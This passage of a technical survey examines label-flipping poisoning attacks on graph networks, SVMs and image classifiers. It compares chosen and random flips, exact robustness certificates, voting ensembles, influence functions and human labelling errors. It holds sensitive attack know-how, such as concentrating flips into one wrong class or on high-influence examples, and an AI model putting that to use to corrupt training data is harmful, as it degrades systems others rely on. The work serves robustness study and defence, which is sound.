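At a 5% budget under the old protocol, the meta attack lowers accuracy by 18.2 points more than random flips do. Under the corrected protocol, the meta attack leaves accuracy at 79.8%. The results for random flips under this protocol appear only as curves, but the gap can't be larger than the total drop in accuracy from the attack. If clean accuracy was about 85%, as in the test with 140 clean labels, the gap was at most 5.5 points, and at least 12 of the original 18.2 points were due to the old protocol.

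At 20%, the protocol accounts for less of the gap. If random flips still left accuracy near 74%, the linear attack's gap would fall from 25 points to about 19 and LAFAK's from 18 to 11. The old tests therefore exaggerated the gap most at small budgets, which are also the most realistic.

The protocol can change which attack looks best. At 5% flips, the meta attack did the most damage of the three under the old protocol and the least under the corrected one, probably because it exploited weaknesses of an untuned network that tuning removed. Tuning also reversed the ranking of two versions of the linear attack. Against an untuned network with 20% flips, the version that can use all seven classes left accuracy at 54.8%, compared with 60.1% for the two-class version. After tuning, the two-class version did more damage, although the seven-class version could have made the same flips.

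The linear attack also uses the correct labels of the test nodes to choose its flips, which could inflate the gap. This seems to matter little, because the attack did almost as well when Lingam and colleagues gave it a model's predictions for those nodes instead. Hiding the links from the attacker made more difference. With 20% flips, accuracy was 63.2% when the attacker had to guess the links from the papers' features, compared with 55.6% when it could see them.

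### Choosing the nodes and choosing the classes

Experiments on CoraFull, a larger citation dataset with 70 classes and 1,400 training labels, compare chosen flips directly with random ones under the corrected protocol. They also include a control that the BadLabel experiments on images lacked. In one version of the linear attack, the attack chooses only which labels to flip, and each flipped label gets a random wrong class. In another, the attack swaps labels between classes of similar size, pairing the largest class with the second largest, the third with the fourth, and so on.

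| Labels flipped | Random nodes and classes | Chosen nodes, random classes | Chosen nodes, paired classes | Damage gap, paired classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.0% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 55.2% | 54.5% | 50.2% | 5.0 |
| 15% | 54.7% | 51.7% | 44.0% | 10.7 |
| 20% | 53.6% | 48.3% | 38.1% | 15.5 |
| 30% | 51.3% | 40.9% | 27.9% | 23.4 |

At a 20% budget, choosing the nodes accounts for about 5 of the 15.5 points, and choosing the classes accounts for the other 10. The 5 points may overstate the effect of choosing nodes, because the random wrong classes are drawn before the attack picks the nodes, so it can favor nodes that happened to get a harmful class. On data with many classes, most of the gap can therefore come from the choice of wrong classes.

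The damage from random flips therefore also depends on how the wrong labels are chosen. Lingam and colleagues prove, using an approximate formula for accuracy, that random flips do the most damage when each class has only one possible wrong label. Wrong labels are more likely to outweigh the correct one when they all name the same class, as with the trucks relabeled as frogs.

The budget ratio is easier to read than the gap here. Flipping 10% of the labels with the paired attack did more damage than flipping 30% at random, so the ratio at that accuracy is above 3. At a 5% budget, however, a simple rule did slightly more damage than any of the optimized attacks. It gave the nodes with the most links random wrong labels, which left accuracy at 55.7%.

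The gap can also be large on graphs with plenty of labels. The ogbn-arxiv dataset has about 169,000 papers in 40 classes, with 91,000 training labels. Flipping 5% of these at random left accuracy at 66.9%, while the linear attack lowered it to 48.2%. With 3% flips, the attack lowered accuracy to 62.2%. The sudden drop between 3% and 5% may mean that the flips began to outnumber the correct labels in some part of a common class. Lingam and colleagues used the dataset's standard split and report no variation between runs for this test.

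### The exact worst case for a wide network

These experiments give only a lower bound on the true gap, and a certificate gives an upper one. If $A_{\text{cert}}$ is an accuracy that no set of flips within the budget can push the model below, and random flips and the best known attack leave accuracies of $A_{\text{random}}$ and $A_{\text{attack}}$, then

$$A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{attack}}\;\le\;\text{true damage gap}\;\le\;A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{cert}}.$$

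An exact certificate finds the true worst case, so it gives the actual gap between the damage from chosen and random flips instead of an upper limit on it. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues derived the first such certificate for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024).

Their method relies on the fact that a network becomes simpler to analyze as its layers get wider. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two examples are to the network:

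$$Q_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f(x_i)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and the average is over random starting weights. The value is large if a training step that raises the score of one example also raises the score of the other. In the limit of infinite width, training the network on the hinge loss, with a penalty on the last layer's weights, gives the same predictions as an SVM with kernel $Q$ and no constant term. For a test example $t$ and two classes, the certificate then takes four steps:

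1. Compute $Q$ for all the training examples and the test example. Flips don't affect it, because it doesn't depend on the labels.
2. Write down the attacker's problem, which is to choose labels $z_i$ within the budget that make the retrained score $\sum_i z_i\alpha_iQ_{ti}$ as unfavorable as possible to the original prediction.
3. Replace retraining with the conditions that a trained SVM satisfies, which tie each example's weight $\alpha_i$, between 0 and $C$, to its position relative to the margin. SVM training is convex, so any weights that meet these conditions are a solution.
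4. Turn the products of labels and weights into linear constraints, and give the problem to a standard solver.

The last step is possible because a label can only be $-1$ or 1. The product $r_i=z_i\alpha_i$ has to satisfy

$$-\alpha_i\le r_i\le\alpha_i,\qquad \alpha_i-C(1-z_i)\le r_i\le C(1+z_i)-\alpha_i.$$

These limits force $r_i=\alpha_i$ when $z_i=1$ and $r_i=-\alpha_i$ when $z_i=-1$, so nothing is approximated. If the solver's worst score still favors the original prediction, no set of flips within the budget can change that prediction. Otherwise, the solution is a successful attack.

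A collective version of the certificate looks for one set of flips that changes as many test predictions as possible. This is the problem an attacker faces in practice, since the victim trains only once. Sabanayagam and colleagues ran it on the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with 20 training labels and 50 test papers. The table gives the share of predictions that survive the worst set of flips, averaged over five runs:

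| Labels flipped, of 20 | Standard graph network | Linear graph network | Network without links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 49.6% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 46.0% | 38.8% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 42.0% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 17.2% |

Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of predictions that change. For the standard graph network, one flip can therefore lower accuracy by at most 13.6 points on average, and two flips by at most 44.4. The gap in damage between chosen and random flips has the same limits, assuming random flips don't improve accuracy. Sabanayagam and colleagues didn't test random flips, so the size of the gap remains unknown.

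These models are fragile mainly because they have only 20 labels. The last column shows that the links aren't the cause. With one flip, the worst case changed 34% of predictions in the network that ignores links and only 14% in the standard graph network. Averaging over neighbors seems to protect against a few wrong labels.

Between three and six flips, the worst case hardly gets worse. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on several datasets and say the cause is unclear. One plausible explanation is that three or four flips in the same class are enough to make the network predict the same label for every paper. Predictions that already had that label would not change, which would explain why the plateaus lie a little below 50%. To change those too, the attacker would have to reverse the classifier, which takes many more flips. This wouldn't explain the steadier decline on Citeseer.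 Looking at the predictions after the worst-case attack would test the explanation.

### Separate worst cases don't add up

The certificate for single predictions guarantees much less, because it assumes the attacker can choose a new set of flips for each test paper. With four of 20 labels flipped, it can't guarantee any of the graph networks' predictions on the two-class version of Cora-ML, although more than 40% survive every joint attack.

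The two limits on the gap can be far apart, as results on Citeseer show. With all six classes and 120 labels, a standard graph network had a clean accuracy of 66%. Its certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions that the single-prediction certificate could guarantee, was 10.7% with one flip and zero with two. But when Lingam and colleagues flipped 5% of the Citeseer labels with their linear attack, the accuracy of a graph network designed to resist changes to features fell only from 68.3% to 62.9%. The models and protocols differ, so these numbers don't give a proper range for the gap. They do show that a certified accuracy of zero is almost no guide to how much damage one attack does across the whole test set.

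Collective certificates avoid this problem but need far more computation. Computing the one for Cora-ML took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days, with only 20 labels. The solver uses three binary variables per label, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so the method handles at most a few hundred labels.

The guarantee is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. With high probability, the difference in scores shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\ln w)/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the number of units in the network's narrowest layer. But nobody has worked out the constants, so the certificate can't be applied with certainty to a particular finite network.

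### When flipping the largest effects first is optimal

The authors of the 2024 certificate and others removed much of the computing cost in April 2026, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. Their shortcut is to make $C$, the largest weight a training example can have, so small that

$$\max_i\sum_{j}|Q_{ij}|\le\frac1C.$$

An SVM chooses its weights by minimizing a function whose slope with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $\sum_j y_iy_j\alpha_jQ_{ij}-1$. No weight exceeds $C$, so the sum is at most $C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|$, which is at most 1. The slope is never positive, whatever the labels are, so every weight rises to its maximum, $C$. The prediction for a test example is then the sign of $\sum_iy_iQ_{ti}$. This is the averaging classifier from the worked example, applied in the feature space of the network's kernel.

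Flips no longer change the weights, so the analysis can ignore retraining. Let $c_i$ be label $i$'s contribution to the predicted class, positive if the label supports the prediction and negative if it opposes it. The lead is the sum of these contributions, and flipping label $i$ lowers it by exactly $2c_i$, regardless of the other flips.

In an invented example with five training labels, A to D are positive and E is negative. The network predicts that test example 1 is positive and test example 2 is negative.

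| Training label | Contribution to prediction 1 | Contribution to prediction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (positive) | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| B (positive) | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| C (positive) | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| D (positive) | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| E (negative) | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Lead | 1.9 | 0.5 |

For test example 1, flipping A reduces the lead from 1.9 to 0.3, and flipping B as well reduces it to −1.1, which changes the prediction. The prediction is certified against one flip but vulnerable to two, because A has the largest contribution and flipping it alone isn't enough. In general, no set of $k$ flips can lower the lead more than flipping the $k$ labels with the largest contributions, so if that doesn't change the prediction, no other set of $k$ flips will.

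Random flips are less effective. No single flip changes prediction 1, and only four of the ten possible pairs change it (AB, AC, AD and BC), so two random flips succeed 40% of the time. Flipping E would help the defender.

The same example shows why worst cases computed separately for each prediction can't be added together. An attacker with two flips can change prediction 1 by flipping A and B, or prediction 2 by flipping E, so neither prediction is certified against two flips. But no pair of flips changes both, because flipping E raises prediction 1's lead to 2.5, which no single further flip can overturn. A collective certificate would guarantee that at least one of the two predictions stays the same.

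Sorting also works for kernel regression, which corresponds to a wide network trained on squared error, because its scores are weighted sums of the labels, as in the linear attack on graphs. With more than two classes, finding the fewest flips that force one particular wrong answer is still NP-hard, but finding the fewest that cause any wrong answer can be done efficiently.

### Voting over parts of the training set

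Earlier certificates protected a specially built classifier instead of analyzing an ordinary one. In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which bases each prediction on classifiers trained on randomly perturbed labels. The noise limits how much a few chosen flips can change the prediction. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, the method works only with linear classifiers and gives overly cautious guarantees, because it ignores how the underlying classifiers work.

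Levine and Feizi took a different approach in 2021. They split the training set into separate parts without looking at the labels, trained a classifier on each part, and let the classifiers vote. A flip can change only one vote. Suppose eight of ten classifiers vote for "truck" and two for "car", and ties go to "truck". An attacker has to turn four votes to change the result, so the prediction is certified against three flips. This assumes the worst case, where one flip is enough to turn any vote.

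The 2026 method computes how many flips it takes to change each vote, then finds the combination of votes that changes the result with the fewest flips. If each "truck" vote in the example takes 20 flips, changing the result takes 80, and the certificate rises from 3 flips to 79. The improvement on real data is smaller but still substantial. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 classifiers based on kernel regression had a median certificate of 219 flips, so half of the correctly classified test images could withstand that many. With 1,000 classifiers, the median was 173. On MNIST, it was 356 flips with 12 classifiers and 82 with 1,200.

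A single classifier trained on all the data did better still. On the MNIST 1s and 7s, its certified accuracy was close to 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. On CIFAR-10, a single classifier had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while the older voting method had certified none beyond 500.

These results don't show whether large image networks are harder to attack than SVMs. The CIFAR-10 classifiers added an infinitely wide layer with no nonlinear activation to features from a network already trained on unlabeled images, so they are much closer to linear classifiers than to the residual networks in the BadLabel tests. The budgets also don't overlap, because the BadLabel tests started with 20% of the labels flipped.

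The certificates do show how much choosing the flips can matter for a single prediction. Their upper and lower limits nearly coincided in these experiments, so for about half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, some set of around 220 flips or fewer (0.44% of the labels) changes the prediction. The same number of random flips shrinks each classifier's average lead by only about half a percent, and the lead doesn't reach zero until 90% of the labels are wrong. For a typical image, the budget ratio could therefore be as high as 200, compared with 2 or 3 in most experiments on overall test error. But each image needs its own set of flips, and an attacker who wants to raise the overall error must use a single set for all of them.

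## Which flips do the damage: near the boundary, far from it, or high influence

The attacks described so far use different ideas about which labels to flip. One is to flip the labels of points near the decision boundary, where a small change to the model is enough to change predictions. Another is to flip those of points far from it, where a wrong label contradicts the model most strongly. An attacker could also ignore distance and flip the labels with the highest influence, meaning the largest estimated effect on the model's loss on other data. A short calculation for a linear classifier shows how these ideas are related.

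### What one flip does to the gradient

The attack on logistic regression that picks new flips at every training step relies on the fact that a flip changes the gradient by a fixed amount. To see why, let $m=y\,w^\top x$ be an example's margin under its correct label, in a linear classifier without a constant term. The flip changes the example's contribution to the training gradient from $-\sigma(-m)\,yx$ to $\sigma(m)\,yx$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The difference is

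$$\sigma(m)\,yx+\sigma(-m)\,yx=yx,$$

because $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$ always add up to 1. The margin drops out. At a margin of 3, the correct label had a pull of only 0.05 and the wrong one has a pull of 0.95 the other way. At a margin of 0, both pulls are 0.5.

With hinge loss, the effect of a flip depends a little on the margin $m$. When $m$ is between $-1$ and 1, the correct label contributes $-yx$ to the gradient and the flipped label contributes $yx$, so the flip changes the gradient by $2yx$. When $m$ is above 1, only the flipped label contributes, and when $m$ is below $-1$, only the correct label does, so the change is $yx$ in both cases. Flips near the boundary therefore get up to twice the weight, which makes it more puzzling that nearest-first was the weakest rule against SVMs on real data.

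### From the gradient to the validation loss

Suppose that training minimizes the average logistic loss over $n$ examples plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2$. At the trained $w$ the gradient of this objective is zero, and one flip makes it $yx/n$. How far $w$ must move to bring it back to zero depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the objective's second derivatives:

$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(m_i)\sigma(-m_i)\,x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I.$$

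To a first approximation, $w$ moves by $-\tfrac1nH^{-1}(yx)$. If $g$ is the gradient of the average validation loss at the trained $w$, that loss changes by about

$$-\frac1n\,g^\top H^{-1}(yx).$$

This is the influence of the flip. It is linear in $yx$, so ranking flips by influence means sorting examples by how far $yx$ lies along the direction $-H^{-1}g$. The best attack on the averaging classifier had the same form.

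In an invented example with two features and $n=100$, let $w=(2,0)$, so that the boundary is the vertical axis. Let $H$ be diagonal with entries 0.2 and 0.1, and let $g=(-0.02,-0.06)$. Then $-H^{-1}g=(0.1,\,0.6)$.

| Example | $yx$ | Distance from boundary | Estimated change in validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | +0.0008 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3 | +0.0030 |
| C | (1, 2) | 1 | +0.0130 |
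| D | (0.2, 2) | 0.2 | +0.0122 |
| E | (3, −2) | 3 | −0.0090 |

Points A and D are equally close to the boundary, but D has 15 times A's influence. B and E are equally far from it, but flipping E would improve the model. Distance from the boundary doesn't predict the harm here, because most of the harm comes from the second feature, which runs parallel to the boundary.

Distance does predict influence when data is plentiful and the classes are round and equally common, as in the earlier worked example. With plenty of data, the validation loss has nearly the same gradient as the training loss, which at the trained $w$ is $-\lambda w$ because it must cancel the penalty's gradient. The influence of a flip is then about $\tfrac{\lambda}{n}w^\top H^{-1}(yx)$. For these classes, $H^{-1}w$ points the same way as $w$, so sorting by influence is the same as sorting by margin, furthest first. This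 may be why the furthest-first rule rivaled ALFA against linear machines. But such flips mainly shorten $w$, which raises the loss without changing predictions until the classifier reverses.

An attacker who uses an off-the-shelf influence tool may get a misleading ranking of which labels to flip. Such tools usually estimate the effect of removing an example, which changes the gradient by $\sigma(-m)\,yx$. Flipping an example has about 21 times the effect of removing it at a margin of 3, but only twice the effect at a margin of 0. Ranking by removal therefore favors uncertain and misclassified examples and underrates confidently correct ones.

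### Why chosen flips add up

To a first approximation, a set of flips moves $w$ according to the sum of $yx$ over the set. Take 200 examples from the worked example with a separation of 1, where $yx$ has mean $(1,0)$ and a variance of 1 in each direction, and flip 20 of them:

| Rule for choosing 20 flips | Sum along the class means | Sum sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | about ±4.5 |
| Nearest-first | 0.3 | about ±4.5 |
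| Furthest-first | 55 | about ±4.5 |
| Furthest along the second feature | 20 | 35 |

Random flips mostly cancel sideways because about half push each way, so their sideways sum grows with the square root of the number of flips. Flips chosen along one direction all push the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to the number. With 2,000 flips among 20,000 examples, the sideways sums are about 45 for random flips and 3,510 for chosen ones. Random flips do not cancel along the line joining the class means, and their effect along that line is what shortens $w$.

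Nearest-first has almost no effect along that line. The examples it flips lie very close to the boundary on both sides, so their pushes are small and partly cancel. An SVM doubles each push, which raises the sum from 0.3 to 0.6, still far below the 20 from random flips. This explains why nearest-first is weak against linear machines, though real data are less tidy than this model.

### Flips interact

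Adding up single-flip influences leaves out how flips affect each other. If $v$ is the sum of $yx$ over all the flips and $H_v$ is the Hessian of the validation loss, a fuller estimate of the change in validation loss is

$$-\frac1n\,g^\top H^{-1}v+\frac1{2n^2}\,v^\top H^{-1}H_vH^{-1}v.$$

The second term contains a product for every pair of flips. The product is positive when the two flips push $w$ in similar directions and negative when they push it in opposing ones. In the invented example, with $H_v=H$, flipping C and D together adds 0.0041 to the sum of their separate effects on the loss, while flipping C and E together subtracts 0.0025 from the sum of theirs.

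The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so the second term eventually dominates. For ten examples identical to C, the first term is 0.13 and the second is 0.225. Even the estimate with both terms is rough here, because ten such flips would turn the boundary by about 53 degrees. With no penalty and plenty of data, $g$ is close to zero, and the second term makes up nearly all of the estimate. The attacker then learns almost nothing from single-flip influence, although a coordinated set of flips can still do great harm.

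Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well the summed influences of individual training examples predict the effect of removing them as a group. They removed groups from the training data of logistic regression models, retrained, and compared the results with the predictions. They used five datasets, including spam, hospital readmissions and handwritten digits, and built 1,700 groups for each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. They tried to make the predictions fail by choosing groups whose members resembled each other or all had high influence on the same test example.

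The predictions were often far off in size, usually too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Those correlations may be high partly because the groups varied in size. An attacker with a fixed budget compares only sets of the same size, which could be harder to rank. Koh and colleagues also constructed datasets on which the ranking failed, so the high correlations on the real data they tested are not guaranteed elsewhere. In the constructed datasets, the error was largest where few other training points lay in the same direction as the removed ones.

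Koh and colleagues tested removals, and influence could be more or less accurate for flips. The Hessian above contains $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is the same for either label, so flipping an example doesn't change the Hessian at the old $w$, but removing one does. When they recalculated the Hessian for each group, the predictions became very accurate on most datasets, which suggests that the change in the Hessian was the main source of error. Influence could therefore predict the new $w$ better for flips than for removals. But flipping confident examples moves the model much farther than removing them, and the approximation is worse for larger moves. Repeating the experiment with flips would show which effect matters more.

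The evidence is weaker for deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates for single examples were fairly accurate for small image networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as the 50-layer ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Their quality also depended on the complexity penalty and the choice of test examples. Because the cause of these failures was unclear, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues returned to the experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and examined the procedures researchers use to check the estimates. A faulty check could make a good estimate look bad. Until it is clear whether the estimates or the checks are at fault, a weak influence-based attack on a large network shows little about how much harm the best flips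 could do.

### Near and far flips in a small network

In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of flipping labels uniformly at random, mostly near the class boundaries, and mostly far from them. They drew two-feature data from ten classes, some of them overlapping, with 100 training examples per class. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of ten units. Each result is an average over five training runs.

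Flips far from the boundaries did the most damage at low noise rates, lowering accuracy significantly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong. Uniform flips do little damage at these rates because the correct label remains by far the most common one. The paper explains that the worst flips create a new boundary far from the true one, although its abstract attributes the damage to noise that "targets decision boundaries", which could be misread as meaning flips near them.

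The experiment also separates the choice of examples from the choice of wrong class. In one condition, Oyen and colleagues picked examples uniformly but gave them the most plausible wrong labels. The result was statistically indistinguishable from class-dependent noise, which depends only on the class, so the extra damage from distant flips came from the choice of examples. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites this work as showing that 20% class-dependent noise lowers accuracy by up to about 20%. That fits poorly with the original results, where class-dependent noise does little harm until about half the labels are wrong.

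Oyen and colleagues also argue from theory that the most damaging examples to flip are those whose correct class leads its nearest rival by the most. For an ideal classifier, however, a simple calculation shows that each flip does about the same damage near the boundary as far from it. Suppose that at some point in feature space a share $p$ of examples, more than half, belongs to one class and the rest to another. The classifier predicts the more common class and is wrong about a share $1-p$. To change the prediction, the attacker has to relabel slightly more than a share $p-\tfrac12$. The classifier is then wrong about a share $p$, so the error there has risen by $2p-1$, about twice the share flipped. Each flip therefore adds about two errors both at $p=0.6$, near the boundary, and at $p=1$, far from it.

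An ideal attacker therefore gains nothing from distance itself. It gains by concentrating its flips, making just enough in one region to outvote the correct labels and none where they would fail to. Simple rules waste flips to different degrees. If nearest-first reverses every label where $p=0.6$, it also flips the minority class, so each flip adds only 0.2 errors on average. If furthest-first reverses every label where $p=1$, each flip adds one error. So nearest-first can be weak even against a model flexible enough to fit every flip, and attackers may do better near the boundary if they flip in one direction only.

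### Human errors on photographs

Natural labeling errors offer another test of the near-boundary idea, because people tend to mislabel hard examples. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel each CIFAR-10 training image, and built five sets of labels from the answers. For each set they made a synthetic copy with the same rate of confusion between every pair of classes, but with the errors assigned to random images within each class. For example, if workers labeled a quarter of the trucks as automobiles, the copy had the same error on a random quarter of the trucks. These synthetic copies are close to the control missing from the BadLabel experiments.

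An ordinary 34-layer residual network had 92.9% accuracy when trained on correct labels. With wrong labels, averaged over five runs, it had these accuracies:

| Source of each label | Wrong labels | Human errors | Same confusions, random images | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 4.3 |
| First worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 6.0 |
| Second worker | 18.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% | 4.5 |
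| Third worker | 17.6% | 85.2% | 91.0% | 5.8 |
| A wrong answer if any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 9.0 |

At the lowest noise rate, human errors lowered performance by about 5 points, while the same errors assigned to random images lowered it by less than 1. The damage can therefore depend heavily on which images are mislabeled, even when nobody chose them to do harm.

On CIFAR-100, with 40.2% wrong labels, the difference was only 1.2 points, small enough to be chance. One possible reason is the large number of classes, since Oyen and colleagues also found that the effect of location seemed to fade as the number of classes grew. Another is that some of the human labels counted as errors are defensible. For example, the official label for a picture of a man holding a flatfish is flatfish, but many workers chose man.

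The copies are not uniform noise, because they keep the workers' habit of confusing similar classes. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, did compare errors on hard examples with uniform flips at equal rates, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained a network on correct labels and averaged its predictions over all epochs. They then took the images with the highest average probability for any wrong class and relabeled each as that class. This is nearly the reverse of BadLabel, which assigns the least plausible class. Networks trained on these labels fitted the errors more easily than uniform ones and reached a much lower peak test accuracy. The paper shows these results as curves, without exact figures for the gap.

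In other comparisons, which kind of noise does more harm can depend on when training stops. In the BadLabel experiments on CIFAR-10, 40% feature-dependent flips did about as much damage as random ones at the best epoch, but less by the end of training. Chen and colleagues likewise found a smaller fall from peak accuracy under their hard-example errors than under random ones.

The way researchers generate the hard-example errors seems to matter little at low rates. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, degraded images with effects such as frost or snow and used several classifiers' answers as labels. They then trained on the original, undegraded images with those labels, and compared the outcome with an older benchmark whose errors come from imperfect classifiers:

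| Source of errors, CIFAR-10 | Wrong labels | Accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4% |
| Frost | 10.1% | 85.0% |
| Pixelation | 11.7% | 84.0% |
| Imperfect classifiers | 19.4% | 79.1% |
| Snow | 19.4% | 78.9% |

At higher rates the pattern of errors mattered more. Severe degradation often led to many classes being given the same wrong label, such as frog or cat, and Islam and colleagues suggest that this imbalance helps explain why some noise-tolerant training methods failed. Their benchmark has no uniform-noise baseline at these rates. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared real web errors with uniform flips at ten matched noise levels, but they introduced the web errors by replacing images and keeping the labels fixed. The web images can also show things that belong to none of the classes, so the comparison doesn't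 isolate the effect of label flips.

### Why hard-example errors can hurt networks

In experiments, Wei and colleagues found that networks fit human errors on hard images more easily than scattered ones, and Chen and colleagues found the same for synthetic errors. Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs in 14 classes with labels from the web, also provides direct evidence that natural errors follow learnable patterns. If its errors depended only on the class, no classifier could agree with more than about 62% of its labels, assuming published estimates of the confusion rates are correct. Chen and colleagues trained a network on half the images, and it agreed with 84% of the labels on the other half, so it must have learned some of the errors as if they were part of the task.

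The reason this lowers accuracy on clean data is less certain. A plausible explanation is that hard images resemble each other and receive the same wrong label, so the errors outnumber the correct labels in some small regions. Random errors, even with the same class confusions, land among correctly labeled images that outnumber them. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026), a study of medical images, suggests a related explanation, in which errors on ambiguous cases partly follow the smooth structure of the classes, so a model that can represent the classes can also represent the errors. The study did not test this explanation separately.

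The conflict with nearest-first on SVMs may then be smaller than it looks. Nearest-first reverses labels on both sides of the boundary, while workers' errors go mostly in one direction. Wei and colleagues report that workers were more likely to answer automobile than truck, and horse than deer. A network can also fit errors locally, which a linear classifier can't, but that alone can't explain the conflict. RBF machines can fit errors locally too, and nearest-first was weaker than random flips against them on every real dataset in the 2012 tests.

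The word "hard" may also mean different things in the two settings. Near an SVM's boundary on overlapping data, both classes are common, so the better prediction is right only slightly more often than the other, and changing it adds few errors. A blurry photograph of a truck still shows a truck, as do similar photographs in the test set. If few training images support the right answer, a handful of wrong labels could change the predictions for all of those test photographs, and each change would count as a full error. This is conjecture, because the human-error experiments did not measure how far the mislabeled images lay from the network's boundary, and an image that is hard for a hurried worker may be easy for the network.

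An experiment could separate the effect of closeness to the boundary from the effect of concentration by comparing scattered and clustered flips, both near the boundary and far from it. It would keep the wrong classes and the number of flips per class fixed. If concentration is what matters, clustered flips should do more damage than scattered ones in both places.

Training methods for noisy labels remove much of the extra harm from mislabeling hard examples. Oyen and colleagues trained 32-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with four such methods, giving each class two possible wrong labels. At a 20% noise rate, average accuracy was 88.5% with class-dependent errors and 88.3% with errors on images that looked similar to another class. At 40%, the accuracies were 81.7% and 77.0%. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), methods that pick out apparently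 clean examples can do considerably worse on such errors than on uniform ones, because correctly and wrongly labeled examples are harder to tell apart.

The best methods nevertheless handle human errors well. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, DivideMix's accuracy was only about 1 point lower under human errors than under the randomly placed copies, while ordinary training's was 9 points lower. DivideMix did far worse under BadLabel at the same rate, though on a different network. Human errors thus fall between random and chosen flips. They are concentrated on particular images, as an attacker's flips are, but enough similar images keep correct labels for a good method to recover most of the lost accuracy.
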